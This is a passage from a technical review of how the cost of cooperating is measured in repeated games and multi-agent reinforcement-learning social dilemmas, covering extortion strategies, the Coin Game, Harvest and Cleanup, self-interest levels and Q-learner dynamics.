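The basin of attraction takes this loss into account and predicts behaviour better. Where cooperation was risk dominant, a 0.1 increase in p* was associated with a drop of about 11 percentage points in first-round cooperation by the fifteenth game. Where p* was above 0.5, cooperation was about as rare as in single-round games, and further increases in p* made no reliable difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell whether p* predicts better than a related index, the distance between δ and the value at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, because the two were highly correlated in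 their data.

Their regression for the fifteenth game also gives a rough human benchmark for the running example. With b = 3 and δ = 0.75, it predicts that 78% of people cooperate in the first round at a cost of 0.5, 71% at 1, 57% at 1.5, 28% at 2, and almost none at 2.5. The last prediction extrapolates beyond the payoffs in the data. On these predictions, experienced people have a switch point of 1.5.

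Individual experiments can differ from this benchmark. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-player game with δ = 0.75 and payoffs equivalent to c = 1.5. In the last games of each session, players cooperated in 44.6% of their choices, and both cooperated in 36% of rounds. These rates cover every round of these games, and early defections set off later ones, so they should be lower than first-round rates.

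δ affects people's cooperation much more once they have experience with the game. For payoffs equivalent to c = 1, Dal Bó and Fréchette's regressions predict that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, but from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. A language model that starts each game with an empty context has no earlier games to learn from, so its response to δ is more comparable with people's response in their first game than in their fifteenth.

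The basin of attraction stops predicting behaviour if players can talk. Boczoń and colleagues ran a four-player game in which cooperation succeeded only if all four cooperated, which raised p* to 0.69. In the first round of the last games, 3.5% of players cooperated without messages, compared with 98.8% when they could chat beforehand. Chat helped much less at δ = 0.5, where cooperation was only just an equilibrium: 30% cooperated in the first round and 4.4% in later rounds. An experimenter who lets language models exchange messages should therefore expect more cooperation than p* predicts, and should plot the results separately from those of games without messages.

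### Games with a known last round

If both players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in it, because its partner can no longer respond. Both players can work this out in advance, so they know that nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change the last one, and they defect there too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It implies that selfish players who know the length of the game, and know that their partner reasons the same way, never cooperate, even over 100 rounds.

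The argument depends heavily on each player's certainty about the other. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish players may cooperate for most of a long game if there is a small chance that one of them plays tit-for-tat. For example, suppose a player in a two-round donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 has a partner who plays tit-for-tat with probability q. Cooperating in the first round lowers the player's score by 1 point, but raises it by 3 points in the second round if the partner plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating therefore increases the player's expected total score if q is above 1/3.

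In longer games, a much smaller q is enough. A selfish partner has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player, because if it defected even once, it would reveal that it is selfish and lose the other player's cooperation. Both players therefore protect their reputations until near the end, when too little is left to gain.

People in experiments behave somewhat like this. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) analyses earlier experiments and a new one. With experience, people came to cooperate until a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and then defect. As they played more games, they started defecting in earlier rounds, as backward induction suggests, but the shift was slow. Cooperation in the last round fell close to zero.

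The basin of attraction helps explain why players start out cooperating. In a game with a fixed length of H rounds, grim trigger and always defect have the same expected payoff when the probability that the other player uses grim trigger is p* = c/((b − c)(H − 1)). At every cost, p* is the same in a four-round game as in a game that continues after each round with probability δ = 0.75, because both average three rounds after the first. Cooperating in the first round is therefore equally risky in both games, even though only the one with a random length has an equilibrium with cooperation.

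Evidence is mixed on whether people cooperate more in games that end at random than in fixed-length games of the same average length. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment that found more cooperation with a random ending, and a public goods experiment that found no difference in average contributions, although contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when the length was fixed. A fixed length is therefore useful for testing whether an agent, including a language model, cooperates only while its partner can still reciprocate.

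### Extortion

When both players use grim trigger, or both use tit-for-tat, they earn the same amount in equilibrium. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can instead use an extortionate strategy, which makes cooperating the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. Extortionate strategies are a type of zero-determinant strategy, which fixes a linear relation between the two players' payoffs whatever the partner does. The name refers to a determinant in the proof, which these strategies set to zero.

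Their proof assumed a game without end. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) extends the formulas to games with a discount factor, so they also apply to the running example. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, a player can guarantee itself twice its partner's expected payoff with the memory-one strategy (0; 1, 1/6, 5/6, 0). It defects in the first round and then acts as follows:

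| Last round (own move first) | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Twice partner's payoff minus own | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperated, partner defected | −1 | 3 | 7 | 1/6 |
| Defected, partner cooperated | 3 | −1 | −5 | 5/6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof needs only a count of how often the extortioner cooperates. Let N_CC, N_CD and N_DC be the expected numbers of rounds with the first three outcomes. The extortioner cooperates in N_CC + N_CD rounds. Since it never cooperates in the first round, each of these rounds follows an earlier one, and the game continues after each round with probability 0.75. This gives a second expression for the same number:

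N_CC + N_CD = 0.75 (N_CC + N_CD/6 + 5N_DC/6)

Multiplying by 8 and collecting terms gives 2N_CC + 7N_CD − 5N_DC = 0. These coefficients are the entries in the fourth column of the table, so over the whole game, twice the partner's expected payoff minus the extortioner's own is zero, whatever strategy the partner uses.

Each time either player cooperates, their combined payoff rises by 2 points, and the partner gets a third of the total. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, which also makes the extortioner cooperate most often. The partner then earns 4.57 points on average and the extortioner 9.14, compared with 8 each if both had always cooperated. The extortioner cooperates in 71% of rounds, so it would look fairly cooperative if judged only by its cooperation rate. Two copies of the extortioner never cooperate with each other, because both defect in the first round and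 neither cooperates after mutual defection.

Extortion requires a long enough game and a low enough cost of cooperating. At c = 1.5 and δ = 0.75, no memory-one strategy can guarantee a player exactly twice its partner's payoff in this way. Extortion also requires a partner who gives in. Against tit-for-tat at c = 1, the extortioner in the example earns 4.92 points on average and its partner earns 2.46, but the extortioner would have earned 8 by cooperating. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this idea with "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner maximizes its own payoff by offering an equal split.

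People give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against extortionate or generous computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one. Under these conditions, after people had learned, they cooperated about equally often with both. An extortionate agent could therefore do well against people who know it is a machine, and a high cooperation rate from its partner would not show that the agent was treating the partner fairly.

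### Partners and rivals

Many well-known strategies fall into two classes, which *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) calls partners and rivals. A partner strategy cooperates with a copy of itself and prevents the other player from earning more than they would from mutual cooperation. Two players using the same partner strategy are therefore in equilibrium. A rival strategy never earns less than the other player, whatever the other player does.

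Always defect and the extortioner are rivals. Whether a strategy is a partner depends on the cost. In the running example, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 and win-stay, lose-shift are all partners at c = 1, but only tit-for-tat and grim trigger remain partners at c = 2. Always cooperate belongs to neither class, because the other player can exploit it without limit.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* looks for strategies that are both partners and rivals, and notes that tit-for-tat and trigger strategies qualify only if players never make mistakes. These strategies also need a game so long that the first round hardly matters, because a partner has to risk cooperating in that round. If the other player defects in the first round and the game then ends, the partner finishes b + c points behind, which is 4 points when c = 1. With δ = 0.75, this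 happens in a quarter of games against a player who always defects.

The distinction helps to interpret agents that defect at low costs. An agent that maximizes its own score should cooperate with tit-for-tat at c = 1, since cooperating earns it 8 points and always defecting earns only 3. If it defects even though it knows its partner's strategy, it may be trying to finish ahead, because always defecting puts it 4 points in front and mutual cooperation ends in a tie.

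### Setting the ending in practice

The standard method in experiments with people is to tell players δ and end the game at random. People understand this reasonably well. In an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, 56% of participants gave the exact expected length for δ = 0.75, and the average guess was 3.81 rounds, when the correct answer was 4. An experimenter can also ask a language model for the expected length when checking whether it understands the payoffs.

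Random endings produce many short games. With δ = 0.75, a quarter of games last one round, which is too short to show how the agent responds to its partner. More than half end within three rounds, and only about 6% last more than ten. Fréchette and Yuksel's block design, which the survey describes, avoids this problem. Players play a fixed block of rounds without knowing whether the game has already ended, and afterwards only the rounds before the random ending count towards their payoffs. A new block starts only if the game did not end during the previous one. The incentives are the same as with an ordinary random ending, but the experimenter sees more moves from each game.

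Chance differences in game length can also affect later games if the agent remembers earlier ones. In the pooled data, people were about six percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if the previous one had lasted 15 rounds than if it had lasted five. The experimenter can remove this source of variation by drawing the lengths once and giving every agent the same sequence. The experimenter may also need a maximum length. A limit of 20 rounds cuts short only about 0.3% of games at δ = 0.75, but announcing it would give the players a known last round.

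The experimenter can also leave the length unstated. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares games with a fixed number of rounds that both players know to games with an arbitrary number. If the prompt gives no length and no probability, the agent has to form its own expectation, and the experimenter can't calculate the cost at which cooperation stops being an equilibrium. A very high δ also makes it hard to tell selfish cooperation from unselfish cooperation. Axelrod's second tournament used δ = 0.99654, which at b = 3 would make cooperation an equilibrium at every cost up to 2.99, so none of the five costs in the running example would separate the two.

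An agent in training also discounts future rewards by a factor γ. If the game continues with probability δ, the agent gives the next round a weight of γδ, which replaces δ in every condition above.

| Ending during training | γ | Weight on the next round | Highest cost for mutual cooperation | p* at c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, δ = 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.33 |
| Random, δ = 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 0.40 |
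| Random, δ = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.69 | 0.78 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.33 |

An experimenter who ends games at random and also sets γ to 0.75 to match δ counts the chance of an ending twice. Mutual cooperation at c = 2 is then no longer an equilibrium for the agent, although the experimenter calculated that it is. To get a weight of 0.75, the experimenter can either end games at random and set γ to 1, or let the game run on and set γ to 0.75.

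When the game ends, the program should also set the term for future rewards in the Q-learning update, γ max Q(s′, a′), to zero. If it instead takes s′ from the first round of the next game, the agent gives that round a weight of γ and learns as though all its games were one long game.

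## Measuring the cost when cooperation takes many steps

In the donation game, an agent cooperates by choosing a single move, and the experimenter sets the cost of that move. Many experiments with learning agents instead use small video games in which agents walk around a grid, collect things and get in each other's way. To cooperate in these games, an agent has to learn a whole course of behaviour, such as leaving some apples unpicked so that more grow. The cost is the reward it misses over hundreds of steps by behaving that way. The rules do not specify this cost, so the experimenter has to decide which behaviour counts as cooperation and then estimate the cost from play.

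### Sequential social dilemmas

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced two games in which cooperation takes many steps. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a set time. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while, leaving all the apples to the other. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that distance.

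Leibo and colleagues counted frequent use of the beam as defection in Gathering and hunting alone as defection in Wolfpack. Both are matters of degree, so they classified policies using two thresholds. In Gathering, a policy is cooperative if it uses the beam less than the lower threshold, defecting if it uses the beam more than the upper threshold, and neither if its use falls in between. A sequential social dilemma is a many-step game in which the payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies meet the conditions for a one-round dilemma: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

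The rules have no parameter c for the cost of cooperating, but some settings have a similar effect. Agents used the beam more after training with scarce apples or longer removals. When apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, agents did not learn to attack, because removing the other player gained them nothing. Their peaceful behaviour in that setting is therefore not evidence that they would give up reward to cooperate.

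The observer can also define cooperation too narrowly. Some wolves learned to find each other and then hunt together, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner. Measuring how long the wolves travelled together would miss the second kind of cooperation. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues note that a game may also have several cooperative outcomes, and the agents may prefer different ones. Two agents may therefore fail to cooperate even when both are willing to, because they want different terms.

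### The Coin Game

The Coin Game is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017), a red player and a blue player move around a 5 × 5 grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take every coin they can, their scores average about zero, because about half the coins each player collects make the other lose 2 points.

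Suppose red is next to a blue coin. If red takes it, red earns 1 point and blue loses 2. If red leaves it and blue collects it, red earns nothing and blue earns 1. Leaving the coin therefore costs red 1 point and makes blue 3 points better off, which matches c = 1 and b = 3 in the running example.

This calculation ignores time. In a common version with a 3 × 3 grid, a new coin appears only after a player collects the current one. *Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (2021) points out that waiting for a partner to fetch a coin therefore reduces how many coins the two players can collect before the game ends.

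Researchers often measure cooperation in this game by the share of coins that match the collector's colour. An agent that ignores colour scores about 50%, so a score of 60% indicates only slight cooperation. A count of matching coins can be misleading because it also rises when an agent collects coins faster.

Versions of the game differ enough to affect comparisons. The next coin has a random colour in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), but the colours alternate in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). The later paper also reports that a bug in the original code, which gave the red player every coin that both players reached at the same time, made the earlier results impossible to reproduce. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a coin of the other colour earns only 0.2 points, so a player who leaves it gives up a fifth as much as in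 the usual version.

Some researchers score each action by its effect on the other player. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) gives an action −1 if it takes a coin that penalizes the other player and 0 otherwise. For games where such a rule is hard to write, *The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) trains a "niceness network" to estimate how much an action changes another agent's future reward. Both scores measure how an action affects the other player but not how much reward the agent gives up, so an agent can score well by helping only when it gives up nothing.

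### Estimating a payoff matrix from trained policies

To estimate the cost, researchers can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single move. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in different environments, some of which encouraged aggression, and sorted the resulting policies into cooperative and defecting ones. They then drew policies from the two sets, had them play each other, and averaged the rewards for each combination. The four averages, R, S, T and P, form an empirical payoff matrix. In Gathering, most of the social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced both prisoner's dilemmas and games in which only greed or only fear gave a reason to defect.

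Lerer and Peysakhovich obtained the two kinds of policy by changing the reward. They trained one pair of agents on their own rewards and another pair on the sum of both players' rewards. The scores they report for the Coin Game imply the following average payoffs to the player:

| | Partner trained on the sum | Partner trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Player trained on the sum | 68 (R) | −56 (S) |
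| Player trained on its own reward | 109 (T) | 2 (P) |

Cooperating for the whole game costs an agent 109 − 68 = 41 points with a cooperative partner and 2 − (−56) = 58 with a defecting one. It raises the partner's score by 124 points if the partner cooperates and 107 if the partner defects. The ratio of cost to benefit is 0.33 with a cooperator, the same as for a single coin, and 0.54 with a defector.

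These costs depend on how well each policy plays. If the selfish agents had learned to collect coins less efficiently, T would be lower, and so would the estimated cost of cooperating. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, also trained agents on individual and shared rewards in a version of the Coin Game, but found that a player with a cooperative partner earned more by cooperating than by defecting, so cooperating had a negative cost. The results may differ because of the policies or because of details of the two versions of the game, so a cost estimated with one set of policies may not apply to another.

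Judging cooperation by exact actions can also fail. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a version of grim trigger that treated any departure from its own learned cooperative policy as a defection. Two copies scored 2 points each, the same as two defectors, because the strategy counted harmless differences in how its partner walked to a coin as defections. A strategy that instead estimated how much its partner had gained by departing from the cooperative policy scored 63 with a copy of itself.

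### Schelling diagrams

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players. Researchers then use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, write R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) for the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector in a group with ℓ cooperators. If ℓ of the *other* players cooperate, a player earns R_c(ℓ + 1) by joining them and R_d(ℓ) by defecting. The vertical gap between the two curves is the cost of cooperating:

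cost = R_d(ℓ) − R_c(ℓ + 1)

Hughes and colleagues drew these diagrams for two five-player games. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area the players have stripped. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from the water supply, which takes time away from collecting apples. The researchers produced cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from collecting apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they produced defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and encouraged the others to clean with a small group reward.

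The following invented numbers describe a five-player game like Cleanup. The fifth column shows the other four players' total gain if this player switches from defecting to cooperating.

| Other cooperators | Player cooperates | Player defects | Cost | Gain to the other four | Cost/gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 28 | 0.14 |
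| 3 | 17 | 24 | 7 | 21 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |

A selfish player defects in every row, although each of the five would earn 20 if everyone cleaned and 4 if nobody did. The first cleaner gives up 2 points and the others gain a total of 20, while the fifth gives up 10 and the others gain 12. An average cost of 5.2 would hide this difference, so an agent's willingness to clean is hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports how many others were cleaning.

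The curves can also cross. In six of the nine games that Guo and colleagues tested, including three versions of Harvest, an agent got more reward by defecting if some of the others defected, but more by cooperating if all of them cooperated. An agent that defects in such a game may be willing to cooperate but expect the others to defect.

### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, reduce a dilemma to a single number by asking how much reward the agents would have to share to resolve it. Each of n agents keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i receives

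R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share s of their own earnings that agents can keep while every agent still does better by cooperating, whatever the others do. It lies between 1/n, where agents split the total equally, and 1, where they keep everything they earn. A low level means agents have to share a lot before their own interests agree with the group's.

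Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the others G in total, and each player keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 players. A player then gains from cooperating when (1 − s)G/(n − 1) is greater than sc. In the two-player donation game, this holds for s below s* = b/(b + c). At b = 3, s* falls from 0.86 at a cost of 0.5 to 0.75, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.55 at costs of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. In the invented cleaning game, the fifth cleaner has the least incentive to cooperate and does so only if 3(1 − s) is greater than 10s. This makes s* 3/13, or 0.23, so each player would have to give away 77% of its reward.

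Nobody can calculate s* this way in a game whose cooperative policies are unknown. Willis and colleagues therefore estimated it by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of environments and over 80 test scenarios that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built to test how trained agents handle unfamiliar situations. The estimate took three steps:

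- They trained one agent alone, then added players one at a time until the group was complete, with each agent keeping its whole reward.
- They lowered s in stages and continued training for 9,000 episodes at each stage, to see when the selfish policies changed to cooperative ones.
- They repeated this with five random starts and chose the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured.

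Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder, because the agents have to abandon a way of playing that already works for them.

| Game | Players | Estimated self-interest level | Weight on another agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None (not a social dilemma) | – |

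The last column shows how much an agent values a point earned by one other agent, relative to a point it earns itself, when they share rewards at s*. In a single-round donation game, a player who gives its partner's points a weight w cooperates if wb is greater than c. At b = 3, the weight needed in Commons Harvest corresponds to a cost between 1 and 1.2, and the weight needed in Clean Up to a cost between 1.2 and 1.5.

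In Commons Harvest, the group's average total jumped from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. But the estimate depends on how the agents are trained. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, the agents also learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s, though more slowly.

Guo and colleagues used a coarser version of the method, training agents that gave each other's rewards a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In the Coin Game, the average return rose from 93 at a weight of 0.25 to 162 at 0.5 and then hardly changed, which fits the ratio of 1/3 calculated above for a single coin. Agents did best in Clean Up at 0.5, close to Willis and colleagues' estimate. In an open-plan version of Harvest, agents needed a weight of 1 to come within 5% of their best return, much more than in Commons Harvest, so the layout and the training method can considerably change the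 weight needed.

### What group measures leave out

Researchers usually report the results for the whole group as well. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced the standard measures in an earlier twelve-player version of Harvest:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents divided by the number of steps.
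- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 if every agent earns the same.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. It is low if they strip the trees early and find nothing later.

Efficiency and sustainability can both rise without anyone giving anything up. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, untrained agents that moved at random had nearly the highest efficiency of the run, because they collected apples too slowly to strip the trees. As they learned to collect faster, efficiency fell to less than half its starting value. Both measures then recovered because the agents learned to hit each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. Fewer agents were collecting at any time, so the apples could grow back. Someone who saw only these two measures might think the agents had learned restraint.

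Equality can fall when a player cooperates. In the invented cleaning game, equality is 1 if nobody cleans, because all five players earn 4. If one player starts cleaning, it earns 2, the others earn 9 each, and equality drops to 0.85. Equality returns to 1 if that player stops cleaning. Sustainability rises if agents are slow to find their first apple.

Measures closer to the cooperative behaviour have similar gaps. Guo and colleagues measure restraint in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map, and note that this number stays high if agents collect nothing. In Cleanup, the total waste removed shows that some agents cleaned, but not which ones bore the cost. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents to dislike earning more than others, and in the successful groups two agents did most of the cleaning. Measuring the cost that each agent accepts requires each agent's cleaning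 record and reward.

### Failing to cooperate and failing to learn

An agent that never cleans may be leaving the work to others, or it may not have learned that cleaning makes apples grow. The main control is to train the same agents on a shared reward and change nothing else. If they then learn to clean, their failure to clean when trained on their own rewards is at least partly due to incentives.

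A poor result with a shared reward is harder to interpret. Each agent can't easily learn which of its actions raised the group's reward, and some agents learn to do nothing because they receive the shared reward anyway. In Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up, agents trained on their own rewards had an average return of 0. The average was 970 for agents with a fully shared reward and 1,780 for agents that gave each other's rewards half weight. Testing several weights is therefore safer than testing only the two extremes.

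Training one agent alone is a useful second check. Perolat and colleagues' agent learned to harvest sustainably when alone on a small map, so the learning method could handle slow regrowth. Willis and colleagues' agents kept Commons Harvest productive with up to four players but depleted it with five or more. Either greed or difficulty coordinating could cause such a collapse, and the shared reward helps distinguish between them.

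Agents may also fail to learn how to defect. In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks attacked more, while in Wolfpack they hunted alone less. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and that hunting together is harder than hunting alone. An agent with a small network may therefore rarely attack in Gathering because it has not learned to aim. Training it where attacking earns much more reward would show whether it can learn to.

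Externality Mushrooms shows why even a successful shared-reward control is not enough. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, so the eater receives only 0.4. Over a whole game, though, a selfish agent generally did better by eating green mushrooms, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the agent benefits later when others eat the new green ones. Agents that Willis and colleagues trained in the full group from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. This looks selfish, but they had not discovered that green mushrooms were better for them, because the reward came many steps later. Agents that began alone, when a green mushroom was worth the full 2 points, did learn to eat green ones.

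If agents learn to eat green mushrooms under a shared reward, this does not prove that agents trained on individual rewards were selfish, because the shared reward makes a green mushroom worth more than a red one from the start. The individually rewarded agents may have failed to learn that cooperating would increase their own reward. To test this, the experimenter can put a cooperative policy into a group of defectors and compare its own reward with what a defector gets in the same place. If the cooperative policy gets more, a defector would gain by cooperating.

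## What independent learners do

An independent learner learns to increase only its own reward and treats the other players as a fixed part of its environment, even though they are learning too. Any cooperation comes from the game and the training method, so its cooperation rate is the baseline for judging any other agent. This baseline is often close to zero, but some purely selfish learners cooperate in almost every round.

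### What one more cooperative move is worth

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the player cooperates and with probability q after the player defects. If the player cooperates in one round where it would otherwise have defected, it loses c immediately. The partner's chance of cooperating in the next round rises by p − q, and that round takes place with probability δ. The extra cooperative move is therefore worth

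−c + δb(p − q).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, the move is worth 1.25 points against tit-for-tat, where p − q = 1. Against a partner who ignores what the player does, p − q is zero and the move loses 1 point. Cooperating pays only if p − q is above c/(δb):

| Cost c | Smallest p − q at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | 1.11 (impossible) |

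The formula is exact for partners who react only to the player's last move. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift also react to their own last move, so a single defection can affect several later rounds.

At the start of training, the partner is usually untrained as well. A table of zeros or a network with random weights responds very little to what the player just did, so p and q are almost equal. A learner that cooperates loses c and gains almost nothing in return, so it starts to defect, and its partner likewise. Once both always defect, p and q are both zero, and cooperating still loses c.

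Exploration makes reciprocity harder to detect. If the partner follows tit-for-tat but makes the opposite move with probability ε, p − q falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε. At c = 1, cooperating with this partner no longer yields a higher return than defecting once ε reaches 0.28.

### Early experiments

The formula fits what Sandholm and Crites found in 1996, when their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had trouble playing against each other. They attributed this trouble to each learner's environment changing as the other adapted, and to neither learner starting with any knowledge of the game that would encourage cooperation. The learners that did best used longer histories, stored their estimates in tables instead of recurrent networks, and explored for longer.

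Two decades later, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* tested a different kind of independent learner, the naive policy gradient. The policy is a set of adjustable parameters θ, and V is the learner's expected return given its own parameters and its partner's. After each step, the learner changes its parameters in the direction that raises V fastest, as if the partner's parameters were fixed:

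θ ← θ + η∇V, where η is the step size.

In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of independent learners ended in mutual defection and earned about −2 per round, the payoff for mutual defection in that version of the game. Results were similar but noisier for learners that had to estimate the gradient from play.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Two identical gradient learners adjust p and q directly, in a game so long that discounting and the first round hardly matter. Cooperating then raises a player's payoff if p − q is above c/b, which is 0.33 at c = 1. The gradient changes p in proportion to how often the partner cooperates, and q in proportion to how often it defects. Both probabilities start at 0.5 and fall. Soon the players defect more than they cooperate, so q falls faster than p. Along this path (1 − p)² + q² stays at its starting value of 0.5, so p is 0.29 when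 q reaches zero. The learners have become slightly reciprocal, but a gap of 0.29 is still below the 0.33 threshold, and with q at zero they settle into mutual defection.

At c = 0.5, the gap only has to reach 0.17, and the learners reach it while q is still 0.14. The gradient then drops to zero, and they keep cooperating in about 17% of rounds. Even this simple selfish learner cooperates less as the cost rises.

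### Cooperation between learners without memory

A learner that remembers nothing about earlier rounds can't retaliate, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium for a pair of them. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, Waltman and Kaymak (2006) describe earlier experiments in which such learners always ended up defecting, but prove that under certain assumptions the learners settle on cooperation.

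The learners have a learning rate of 1, so each action's estimate is the last payoff it brought. They choose by the Boltzmann rule, which picks an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimate and τ is the temperature. When τ is close to zero, a learner almost always takes the action with the higher estimate. It takes the other with a probability of about e^(−g/τ), where g is the gap between the estimates.

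In the donation game, two defecting learners estimate the payoff of defecting as 0 and that of cooperating as typically −c, because the last attempt to cooperate met a defection. They reach mutual cooperation only if both try cooperating in the same round, which has a probability of about e^(−2c/τ). Two cooperating learners estimate the payoff of cooperating as b − c and that of defecting as 0. Their cooperation breaks up if either one tries defecting, which has a probability of about e^(−(b − c)/τ). As τ approaches zero, the pair spends nearly all its time in whichever state is harder to leave, which is mutual cooperation if b − c > 2c, or equivalently c < b/3.

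With b = 3, these learners cooperate at a cost of 0.5 and defect at costs of 1.5 and above. The two states balance at a cost of exactly 1. An experimenter who plotted the cost curve would find a switch point between 0.5 and 1.5 and might mistake it for reciprocity, although neither learner can respond to anything its partner does.

How the learners explore matters a great deal. If they instead explore at a small fixed rate regardless of their estimates, a single experiment in a round is always far more likely than two. By the same count, they should then defect whatever the cost of cooperating. Waltman and Kaymak also found in simulations that their results held up fairly well when they relaxed their assumptions.

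### How Q-learners can leave mutual defection

Learners that remember the last round can learn to reciprocate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can start out always defecting and end up playing win-stay, lose-shift. They were studying why pricing algorithms sometimes learn to keep prices high. Both players choose their actions from the same table, which estimates the value of cooperating and of defecting after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Standard Q-learning updates the table, and play begins as if both players had just defected.

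When a learner's partner is a copy of itself, only three strategies are consistent with the learner's own estimates: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is not consistent because the learner's table must hold the best action after every outcome, and tit-for-tat does not choose the best action after a single defection. It is not subgame perfect for the same reason. Win-stay, lose-shift is consistent if exploration is rare and γ is above c/(b − c), the same limit as before. In the running example, costs below 1.29 meet the condition on γ.

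The players start as defectors, so defecting has the higher estimate after every outcome. The estimates for cooperating have to be optimistic, but within limits. Write Q(DD, C) for the estimate of cooperating after mutual defection, and so on. The conditions are:

- Q(DD, C) must be above P/(1 − γ), the value of defecting forever. Otherwise the players never try cooperating.
- Q(CC, C) must be above (P + γR)/(1 − γ²), and Q(DD, C) below it. This is the value, starting with a round of defection, of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Q(CC, C) must also be above Q(DD, D).
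- Q(CC, C) must be below R/(1 − γ), the value of cooperating forever, so that steady cooperation raises the estimate instead of lowering it.

At c = 1, the three limits are 0, 3.43 and 8. The starting values Q(DD, D) = 3, Q(DD, C) = 2, Q(CC, D) = 6 and Q(CC, C) = 5 satisfy the conditions. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, the two players then go through the following stages:

| Rounds | What both players do | What changes in the table |
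|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Defect | Q(DD, D) falls from 3 to 1.95, below Q(DD, C) |
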